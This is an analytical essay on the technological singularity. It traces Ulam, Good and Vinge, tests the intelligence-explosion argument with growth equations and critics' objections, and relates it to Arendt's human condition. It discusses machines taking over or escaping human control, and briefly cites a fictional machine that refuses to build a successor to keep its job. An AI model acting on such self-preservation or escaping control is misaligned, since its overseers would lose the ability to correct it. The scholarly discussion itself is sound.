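# Would an intelligence explosion change the human condition? The technological singularity from Good and Vinge to 2026

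## What does it mean to ask whether a singularity would change the human condition?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history that technology would cause. Most writers who use the term today have in mind computers that come to exceed human intelligence and then improve themselves faster than any person can follow. The earliest known use of "singularity" for a break of this kind does not mention intelligent machines. It appears in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), a memorial article by Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann's friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life", which made history seem to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

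The wording of the singularity remark is Ulam's own. He quoted the sentence before it, in which von Neumann worries that people may lose interest in abstract science, but he paraphrased the remark itself and gave no date for it. Ulam (1957) also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter of 30 December, that he had written the first draft of the article in haste. It would therefore be unwise to rely heavily on the exact phrasing, but the general meaning agrees with what von Neumann had published himself. Two years before his death, von Neumann (1955) described in *Can we survive technology?* a "rapidly maturing crisis" in a world too small and too poorly organised for its own technical progress. He traced the crisis partly to the speed of that progress and its probable further acceleration. He expected the effects to reach well beyond engineering, since even smaller technological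 changes "profoundly transform political and social relationships". The editors of *Fortune*, which published the essay, later picked out its worries about the atomic bomb and climate change.

Some later writers have taken the remark to be about computers. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020), a paper on artificial intelligence in the law, quotes it and describes the sentiment of the time as a worry that computers might reach or overtake human intelligence. Nothing in the sentence supports this. Three pages later, Ulam describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata but does not connect it to the remark. The remark he recorded is about people's way of life, which was changing ever faster and might change so much that it could not continue in any familiar form. Whether intelligent machines would cause such a change is a separate question.

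### The basic terms

A singularity in mathematics is a point where a function ceases to be defined. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, and its value grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero from above. An "essential singularity" is a narrower technical term for a point near which a function behaves more wildly than that. Close to z = 0, for example, the function e^(1/z), where z is a complex number, comes arbitrarily near to every possible value. If Ulam meant the phrase technically, he had in mind a point where extrapolation fails, rather than a quantity growing to infinity. On the next page he says that knowledge of history shaped von Neumann's forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". This supports the technical reading, because analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is known and cannot be carried through a singular point. But Ulam does not draw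 the link himself, and "essential" may be just an ordinary adjective. He also acknowledged that the forecasts were uneven. Von Neumann had guessed the course of the Second World War remarkably well, but had then wrongly expected another calamity almost at once.

The British statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument about machines in 1965. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and he called this runaway process an intelligence explosion. Researchers now call the loop behind it recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

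A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Good called it an ultraintelligent machine. Engineers could build one through decades of ordinary work, without an intelligence explosion. An explosion could also stall at some technical limit before it produced a superintelligence.

"Technological singularity" is a looser expression than either of these. Writers agree that it refers to a break in history but disagree about what marks the break. Some look for runaway growth in intelligence, some for a point past which nobody can predict events, and some for change that keeps getting faster. Whichever they choose, they usually connect it to what would happen to people. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that did most to spread the term, opens with the forecast that the human era will end shortly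 after people create superhuman intelligence. What would end if that forecast came true?

### Arendt's account of the human condition

*The Human Condition*, by the political thinker Hannah Arendt, offers the most useful vocabulary for an answer. It was published in 1958, the same year as Ulam's article. Arendt began with the launch of the first artificial satellite in 1957 and her astonishment that it was met with relief, as a first step towards escape from "men's imprisonment to the earth". She observed that philosophers had called the body a prison for the soul, but that nobody had ever thought of the earth as a prison for the body.

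Arendt used "the human condition" to mean the circumstances under which people exist, and she listed them as "life itself, natality and mortality, worldliness, plurality, and the earth". Natality is the fact that new people keep being born who can begin something nobody planned. Mortality is the fact that everyone dies. Worldliness means that people live in a durable world of things they have made, such as houses and tools, and that this world ought to outlast its makers. Plurality is the fact that "men, not Man, live on the earth". All people are alike in being human, but no one is the same as anyone else who has lived or will live. The earth gives people a habitat where they can move and breathe without effort or equipment, and Arendt called it the "very quintessence" of the human condition.

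Arendt linked these circumstances to human activities. Living bodies need food and upkeep, so people labour. They also want lasting things, so they make them, which she called work and distinguished from labour. And because people are many and different, they have to deal with one another directly, through speech and deeds, which she called action and considered the root of politics. If human beings were copies of one model, she argued, action would be a needless luxury, since general laws of behaviour would cover everything they did.

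Arendt distinguished the human condition, the circumstances in which people live, from human nature, or what people are. She doubted that anyone short of a god could define human nature, or even that people have a nature in the sense that other things do. The most radical change in the human condition she could imagine was emigration to another planet. The emigrants would live under conditions largely of their own making, and labour, work, action and even thought as we know it would no longer make sense, but they "would still be human". Her distinction lets us ask whether technology would change the human condition without first settling what human nature is, or whether it exists. It also means that the human condition could change without people becoming a different species.

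There is a complication in how she used the term. Arendt held that people's own products condition them in return, so that anything with a lasting place in human life becomes part of the human condition. In this wide sense every successful invention has changed it, the zip fastener included, and the question answers itself. It has content only if one keeps to the short list of circumstances that have framed every life so far. (Whether that list is as fixed as it looks is open to doubt; Weiss (2007), for one, thinks that talk of a posthuman turning point rests on a poor understanding of what people are in the first place.)

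### Four claims under one word

Someone who predicts a singularity may be predicting any of four things. A break in technology would mean that discoveries and inventions arrive far faster than they would have under the earlier trend. A break in economic growth would mean that output doubles in months, for example, instead of decades. A break in institutions would leave courts, governments, firms or universities unable to function as they did before. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* uses the word in this sense, since its subject is the law. A break in the human condition would change one of the circumstances on Arendt's list.

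None of these claims entails another. Machines could settle most of the open problems in mathematics within a year without raising national income much. An economy could double every year while everyone in it still grew old. Software could replace judges in a country where people still die at eighty, as their parents did. Biologists might also end ageing through gradual laboratory work, without an intelligence explosion. The four changes may still be causally linked, perhaps strongly, but anyone who argues from an intelligence explosion to a changed human condition has to establish those links, because evidence of faster invention is not by itself evidence about birth, death or life among equals.

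A recent definition shows how easily the claims merge. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, acknowledges that there are many definitions but sees a common spirit in those that stress technological change and its effect on the biological side of the human condition. Erden contrasts these with definitions that centre on economics or sociology, such as those of the economist Robin Hanson and the systems theorist Francis Heylighen. Erden then describes the singularity as a period of greatly accelerated advance, in which major breakthroughs occur in extremely short times and together drive "a fundamental shift in the human condition" on a timescale that matters to an individual life. Erden considers the old objection that nothing in the real world reaches infinity to be trivial. On this account, endless acceleration is an idealisation, and the real phenomenon is a threshold,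 comparable to a phase transition such as the freezing of water.

This definition is closer to Ulam's remark than most modern ones, and its measure of a single lifespan is worth keeping. But Erden includes the shift in the human condition in the definition, which makes it true by definition that a singularity changes the human condition. A reader could accept all the rapid breakthroughs and still deny the shift, so the shift needs an argument. The emphasis on biology is also too narrow, since it covers ageing and death but hardly touches plurality or the made world, which a superintelligence might affect without altering anyone's body.

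### A working test

The claim about the human condition alone could usefully be called the "anthropological singularity". "Anthropological" here refers to philosophical anthropology, the attempt to describe what all human beings share. *Self-transcendence*, a scholarly chapter on Arendt, notes that readers can take her book as a general anthropology in this sense. The phrase has no fixed meaning, and writers have used similar phrases for different things. *A Second Human Singularity?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, concerns the origin of human mental powers, which some researchers trace to social learning after the brain stopped changing biologically 60,000 to 70,000 years ago. In a 2012 essay, the political theorist Roger Berkowitz described the singularity as "a merging of humans and machines into a common species".

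Berkowitz also wrote the nearest scholarly precedent, *The Singularity and the Human Condition* (2018), which reads Arendt as describing the loss of human plurality to a technological singularity. The scientific worldview causes this loss by altering the earthly and worldly conditions of life and turning people who were once subject to fate into builders of their own world. This is a claim about the human condition, but hardly one about a sudden break, because the transformation belongs to the whole modern age. On this reading, it does not require superintelligent machines, and people can still resist it by continuing to think.

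In this report, an anthropological singularity is a lasting break in one or more parts of the human condition that happens within about one lifetime. To count, the change must affect something that has held for all human lives, reach most people, and be hard to reverse.

Literacy and monarchy have mattered enormously, but many people have always lived without them, so their rise or fall does not change a universal circumstance. The requirement of reach excludes exceptions such as the few hundred astronauts who have lived off the earth for a time, since the human condition is still an earthly one. Labour is a harder case. Arendt expected automation to empty the factories within a few decades and thought that a fundamental aspect of the human condition was at stake, but she also pointed out that freedom from labour was an old privilege of the few. Those few lived on the labour of others. Somebody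 has always had to do the labour, and a change would count only if it altered that fact for most people.

The limit of a lifetime excludes gradual change. Over enough centuries, almost anything about human life may shift without anyone living to know both states. Requiring that the change be hard to reverse excludes episodes such as the lockdowns of 2020, which transformed daily life for billions of people within weeks and then ended. These thresholds are rough ("most", "about", "hard"), rougher than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's criteria for a posthuman condition, some of which contain numbers. They also apply whether the change is good or bad. Arendt could think of nothing worse than a society of labourers without labour, but people who long for one could still agree with her on whether it had arrived.

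The smartphone fails the test because it does not alter anything that has held for all human lives. It does well on reach, speed and permanence, since it spread to most of the world's adults in under two decades and would be very hard to withdraw. Yet its owners still grow old and die, depend on somebody's labour for their food, and live among people who are their equals and unlike them. It has changed how people keep company with each other, but plurality in Arendt's sense is the fact that there are many different people, and that stays true however they talk to each other.

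Suppose that a treatment stopped biological ageing and that most people received it within fifty years. Everyone who lives long enough ages, so the change would affect a universal circumstance, and by assumption it would be wide and quick enough. It would also be hard to reverse, because few people would give the treatment up, although a treatment that needed regular doses would last only as long as the supply did. The end of ageing would therefore count as a change in the human condition, even if people still died of accidents, violence and infections, because death would no longer come at the end of a natural span. Arendt herself suspected that the hope of living far beyond a hundred years came from a wish to escape the human condition. Birth might change too. A population that hardly died could not keep having children at the old rate without growing very large, and if it had fewer children,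 there would be fewer of the newcomers on whom, in Arendt's account, every new beginning depends.

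## What did I. J. Good argue, and does his conclusion follow?

Good broke codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and, according to the IEEE Computer Society, helped design the second version of Colossus, an early electronic computer. By 1951 he was thinking about machines that design other machines, a subject he touched on in a book review that year. His best-known statement of the idea, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), drew on two talks, one in October 1962 at a Los Angeles conference on biological communication and one in January 1963 at a meeting of electrical engineers.

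The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good offers little support for this. He later says that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and might solve problems that "microbes and men" have created. He does not explain why people could not solve those problems without it, or why the machine has to come early. Most of the paper is a theory of memory and meaning in the brain, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Good included it because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network, which people would teach much as they teach a child.

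Good makes the argument in one paragraph. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine would outdo people at that too. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He infers that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

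The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the passage usually leave out the proviso that the machine be docile. Without it, the passage reads like a promise. The proviso is still odd, because people would be taking the machine's advice on how to restrain it and would need a reason to trust that advice before the restraints were in place.

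Good also answered an objection that the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had made on British television in August 1962. Bowden said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation to support this. He also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date.

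### Good on human life, and his change of mind

The 1965 paper has only a few remarks about people after the explosion. Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what one economist had estimated J. M. Keynes to be worth to the world, but was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. He thought the human race might become redundant, and that people would fear and respect the machines and perhaps even love them. He wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way" and did not try to describe the change.

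He had said more in earlier work. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture given at IBM in December 1958, Good (1959) predicted that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer have to work. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) foresaw overpopulation once machines had helped to eliminate disease, and unemployment once they had designed efficient robots. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations because he feared that several would come into conflict. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

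Good probably reversed his opening claim later, although all the evidence comes from Barrat and Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton. When Good received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he wrote a short biography of himself in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'", because international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Before she found the document, Pendleton had already told Barrat that Good had changed his mind.

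Barrat overstates this change by presenting it as an optimist's reversal. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome forty years earlier, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) he proposed an association to deal with the dangers. In 1998 he changed his estimate of which outcome was likelier. He did not abandon the idea of an intelligence explosion, and his new fear makes little sense without it.

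### The argument step by step

Good compressed his argument so much that it helps to write out the steps, including those he left unstated:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. It can also design a machine better than itself, and will do so.
5. Each successor will do the same, and the improvements will stay large enough and come quickly enough.
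6. Machine intelligence will therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

A machine that designs better than any person might still be unable to improve on its own design. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it. But Good's definition compares the machine with "any man", and thousands of people with decades of shared experience would have designed it. The machine could be a better designer than each of them and still be no match for the whole industry. One possible reply draws on Good's 1962 essay, where he noted that machines could exchange information so fast that several of them would act as one, whereas human committees have to talk. If engineers can build one ultraintelligent machine, they can presumably build many, and a large number of well-connected copies might outperform an industry.

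Good's conclusion also requires the machine to use its ability to design better machines. Good knew of a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

The premise about the size and speed of the improvements is the weak point, because an endless series of improvements need not add up to much. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives a counterexample in which each generation improves by half as much as the one before. If the first machine has intelligence 1 and its successors add 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on forever, every machine is better than its predecessor but none reaches 2. Good was therefore wrong to write "unquestionably". His conclusion does not follow without a further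 premise about how large the gains would be.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out a version of Good's argument in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. The last step relies on what he called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence "always" yields a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

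Suppose designers with intelligence 1 can build a machine with intelligence 1.1. If the thesis is true, that machine is a 10 per cent better designer and can build one with intelligence 1.21. After ten such generations intelligence is about 2.6, and after fifty it is about 117. The thesis therefore rules out Walsh's series, in which the gains shrink.

Good's argument does not establish how long an intelligence explosion would take. If the first generation of machines took a year to design and each later one took twice as long as the last, ten generations would take 1,023 years. If each took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into two years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff explored the second possibility in 1985, reasoning that faster computers would design their successors faster.

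### The growth equation

A simple equation covers all these cases:

dI/dt = k · I^r

Here I is the level of machine intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the initial pace, and r, the returns parameter, measures how strongly a gain in intelligence speeds up the next gain. Let I = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year, so intelligence initially rises at 10 per cent a year whatever the value of r.

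When r = 1, the solution is I = e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth. For any other r, it is I = (1 + (1 − r)kt)^(1/(1 − r)). With r = 0.5 this becomes (1 + t/20)², and with r = 1.5 it becomes 1/(1 − t/20)², whose denominator reaches zero at year 20.

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 18 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
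| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With r = 0.5, the first doubling takes about 8.3 years and the second about 11.7. With r = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. With r = 1.5, which gives hyperbolic growth, the first three take about 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 years, and the doubling times keep shrinking so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years.

The value of r alone is a poor guide to how soon anything dramatic would happen. With r = 1.1 and the same k, the formula reaches infinity only after 100 years, and after 20 years intelligence stands at 9.3, not far above the exponential case. Researchers have begun to estimate r for current AI research, but an estimate slightly above 1 would not by itself imply an explosion within anyone's lifetime.

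No machine can be infinitely intelligent. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom mentions the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy. A real machine has finite volume and energy, so it can store only a finite amount of information. The equation has no such limit because it keeps k and r fixed however large I becomes. It reaches infinity at year 20, so it must stop describing the machine before then.

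In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to human population growth and found that the number of people would become infinite in 2026. The actual number this year is a little over eight billion. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this example to warn against extrapolating from a period of accelerating growth. But population did grow enormously while the curve still fitted, and in the table machine intelligence has already risen four-hundredfold one year before the equation reaches infinity. Good's conclusion depends on how far intelligence rises before its growth slows, which the equation cannot determine.

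### Is human level a tipping point?

Some critics doubt that human-level machines would trigger an intelligence explosion. Walsh describes human intelligence as one part of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to humans. He sees no reason why runaway growth should begin at the human level, and he asks whether that level means the intelligence of the average person or of the cleverest person who ever lived. People sometimes answer that humans are special because only they can build things that amplify their own intelligence. Walsh thinks this begs the question, because it assumes that people are intelligent enough to build the machine that starts the process. He allows that some other level of intelligence might be a tipping point.

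Good had more or less agreed that the human level is nothing special, but drew the opposite conclusion. In 1962 he pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and that only about a million of those years involved creatures in human form. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with the baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. The percentages are guesses, and the time evolution took is a poor guide to what engineers find difficult. Still, if the human level is nothing special, engineers who reach it have no obvious reason to get stuck there.

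Human level matters to Good's argument because humans currently design the machines. The threshold is the point at which machines become better than humans at building machines. That seems to me reason enough to single out the human level, but it does not show that growth becomes explosive there. If r is below 1, machines could take over their own design completely and each doubling would still take longer than the last.

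In 1958 Good also thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so the transition would be very short. He was wrong, since AI systems were useful for translation and image recognition long before they could help design their successors.

### Does design ability keep pace with intelligence?

Chalmers had little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observed that Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing important, and that a relatively small difference in design ability seems to account for this large difference in results. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it provides no evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement. He adds that it conflates intelligence with the ability to design computers,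 since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to do what he did.

Walsh makes the related point that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Speech recognition systems had improved greatly by 2016, but it was people who had improved deep learning, the method behind them. Walsh says the same of people, who can learn a new task much more easily than they can learn to learn better. His observation about deep learning is now out of date, because AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors. His objection also does not apply to an ultraintelligent machine as Good defined it, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity surpasses them at AI research too. It has more force against Chalmers's first step, where a machine might match people on most tasks and still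 be a mediocre researcher.

The thesis also only has to hold until machines are far more intelligent than us, despite the "always" in Chalmers's wording. Some supporters set the target at a hundred to a thousand times human intelligence, which would take between 49 and 73 generations at a gain of 10 per cent per generation. One example from the 1940s is not nearly enough evidence that the thesis would hold for that long.

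Thorstad's broader objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. If AI research follows this pattern, each generation of machines will face harder problems than the one before.

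The semiconductor example also supports the other side. Chips kept improving exponentially throughout those decades because the industry increased its research effort enough to offset the growing difficulty. In Good's scenario, the machines would supply the extra effort. Suppose research capacity grows as I^a and the difficulty of the next percentage gain grows as I^b. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to I^(a − b), which makes r equal to 1 + a − b. That rate rises over time if a is greater than b and falls if a is smaller. Bostrom's later account of an intelligence explosion, which Thorstad discusses, has much the same structure. It sets the rate of change equal to design effort divided by the difficulty of making progress.

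Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He says exhaustion is a property of the problem, so changing the researcher cannot remove it. This is true, but it only means b is above zero. It leaves open whether a is larger than b, and Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth already include declining research productivity.

He also argues from performance. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in players' ratings, and he reports similar results for protein folding and weather forecasting. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

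Whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten-to-one odds. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Walsh notes more generally that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. (A quantity that grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at year 20 still becomes infinite then on a logarithmic scale.) Neither scale is the correct one for intelligence itself. The useful question is how much a given gain, however one measures it, speeds up the next round of AI research, and chess ratings provide very little evidence about that.

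### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A research process can be slow overall even if most of its parts are fast. Thorstad illustrates this with an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm can speed up without limit but the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times faster, because that tenth still takes as long as before. Mines, chip factories and power stations may limit AI research in the same way, since nobody can suddenly build them thousands of times faster.

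The calculation is correct for a fixed procedure. But an intelligent designer can change the procedure, perhaps by finding a method that avoids the slow step or by getting more out of existing chips. How far this could go is uncertain, and experiments that take months of physical time would be hard to avoid entirely. Thorstad writes in his summary that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his argument shows only that it would slow growth until someone overcame it. A tenfold acceleration of AI research would itself be a large change.

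Physical limits are more final. Engineers cannot push unlimited energy through a circuit without overheating it, and Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Walsh adds that intelligence itself may have limits, perhaps not far above the human level. In 1962 Good wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise and "mentally unbalanced", just as firms and countries can be too large. He concluded that machines probably face no limit near the human level.

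His reasons were mostly about the human body. A larger head would make people top-heavy, and neurons may already be as small as they can be without becoming too noisy. Neither restriction applies to a machine, which can fill a building and whose components Good expected to be about a million times faster than neurons. Walsh accepts that the physical limits on electronic machines are probably much higher than the biological limits on brains. Physical limits mean that growth must end somewhere, but they undermine Good's conclusion only if they lie close to the human level, which nobody has shown.

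Thorstad argues that sustained growth through several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not produced evidence to match. He does not claim to have proved an explosion impossible. His criticism is fair, given Good's "unquestionably" and Chalmers's single example. An explosion remains a real possibility, however, because most of the objections are reasons to expect a lower value of r or an earlier end to growth, and how much lower or earlier depends on facts about AI research that arguments from definitions cannot supply.

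### A conclusion about machines

Suppose that Good's defenders could answer every objection. They would have shown that machines will come to exceed the best human minds by a very wide margin. Human beings enter the premises only as the builders of the first machine and as the standard of comparison. No premise mentions how long people live, whether they must labour or how they live with one another. Good himself says only that people would not *need* to make another invention, which is compatible with their continuing to invent things for pleasure, or with their dying out. (Vernor Vinge complains that Good stopped short of the most disturbing consequences in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 essay.)

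Good came closest to addressing Arendt's human condition in his 1958 lecture, when he said that people would no longer have to work. That does not follow from an intelligence explosion alone. Machines that solve every problem in science would also have to grow food and maintain houses, or direct robots that did, and the benefits would have to reach most of the world's people. The machines would also need the aim of serving human beings. Good recommended this aim but did not explain how anyone could give it to them.

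## What did Vernor Vinge add?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote award-winning science fiction. In an interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He first published the idea in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He later listed the column in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

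In the column he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He drew his evidence from fiction writing, his own trade. He thought writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

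Vinge set out the idea in full ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993.

### Four routes and a date

Where Good had expected an artificial neural network, Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in any of four ways:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity.
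- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. This is a weaker reason than it looks, because the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, as he pointed out, and a stall in hardware would delay all three.

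The steady improvement of hardware was also the main basis for his date. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but a little over four years remain until the end of 2030.

Vinge's window resembles an estimate that was current when he wrote. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed. If the second minority was right, Vinge wrote, computers might be short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion, and the singularity might never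 happen. His window therefore relied on the middle of a range of informed estimates that differed by a factor of ten million. He also expected the software to take many false starts, so that machines would become self-aware only once their hardware was well ahead of the brain's.

### Intelligence amplification

Vinge used the term intelligence amplification (IA), in contrast to AI, for the improvement of human minds through networks and interfaces. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he extended the term to improvement through biology. He thought IA was very likely much easier than AI. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people, so building on them should be easier than working out what they are and then building a machine that matches them. In 1993, he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence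 test.

He suggested projects including teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, portable access to networks, and direct links to the nervous system. Even a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke victims. He most emphasized the internet, which he thought might bring on the singularity first.

Several of these things now exist, but AI has turned out to be the faster road. The engineers who built today's AI systems did not first have to work out what human beings are. They trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, much as Good had expected. Chess also suggests that amplification may be only a stage. For some years a person with a computer could beat the computer alone, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Vinge himself was less sure of IA by September 1998, when he ranked the possibilities in an email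 discussion that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) held about his ideas. He put a very sudden takeoff in finely distributed computer systems first, no singularity at all second, and IA in a tie for third place. (He called betting on such things "really foolish".)

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would prove safer than AI, since people would take part in the change, but he concluded only that it might give them more options. One of his reviewers had warned that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that people have evolved to compete in deadly ways, so a creature built from scratch might be more benign than an improved human.

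IA also matters to the question of the human condition because it would change people themselves. In Good's argument, people build the first machine and then stay as they are while machines become more intelligent. If people amplify themselves, some of them become the superhuman beings. Vinge kept this possibility in his later definition, writing in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) that we may "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

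### What Vinge changed in Good's argument

Good described a runaway process. Vinge kept the process, but wrote in the 1993 paper that "superhumanity" was the essence of the singularity. He thought that von Neumann, who had spoken of a singularity earlier, was still thinking of normal progress rather than superhuman minds. Vinge expected that without such minds, people would get a glut of technology that they would never properly absorb.

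He was not consistent about this, since a few pages later he calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity. The difference matters because a superintelligence could exist without an explosion. Vinge came closer to settling the question in 1998, when he answered 13 people whose comments on the idea Hanson had collected for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson's follow-up post, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, quotes Vinge's answer that extremely rapid progress was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. On this view, a slow arrival of superhuman minds would still be a singularity.

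Vinge compared the singularity with the rise of human life on earth. Other animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, because each variation has to succeed or fail in the real world. People can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials even faster would make our future as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals.

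The comparison gives a reason to expect faster progress wherever thinking can replace trying things out. It gives less reason to expect it on problems that need experiments, which can't be hurried. It also doesn't support Vinge's suggestion that everything might change within a month or two, or even a day or two, since the rise of humankind took hundreds of thousands of years. Hanson objected in the email discussion that processors had become enormously faster over a century without much increase in the rate of progress. The computer scientist Hal Finney replied that there might still be too little computing power in the world to make a difference. Finney's reply was fair in 1998, but it also meant that past experience could not yet confirm Vinge's mechanism.

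Vinge disagreed with Good most sharply about control. He thought that people could no more use Good's machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use us. Good's view therefore depended heavily on his proviso that the machine be docile. But the analogy proves less than Vinge wanted, because rabbits did not design us or influence what we care about. A gap in intelligence also does not by itself determine who serves whom. Parents serve infants who understand almost nothing, because parents evolved to have that aim. People would have to give a machine a corresponding aim, and Vinge was right that they could not assume it would have one.

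### Selves that grow, copy and merge

In the last part of the paper, Vinge makes a claim about human life that Good never made. He writes that the singularity is troubling because it "contradicts some of our most deeply held notions of being", and not only because humankind would lose its central place. In a revised version, *Technological Singularity*, he strengthened the claim by dropping "some of".

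His reasons depend on a distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a faster human mind, while a strongly superhuman one differs from ours in kind, as a person's mind differs from a dog's. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would produce any human insight, however fast the dog thought them. He then assumed the best outcome he could imagine, in which people become their own successors, those who prefer to remain unaltered are treated kindly, and lives can last as long as the universe can be made to last. He argued that even then nobody would live for ever as the person they are now.

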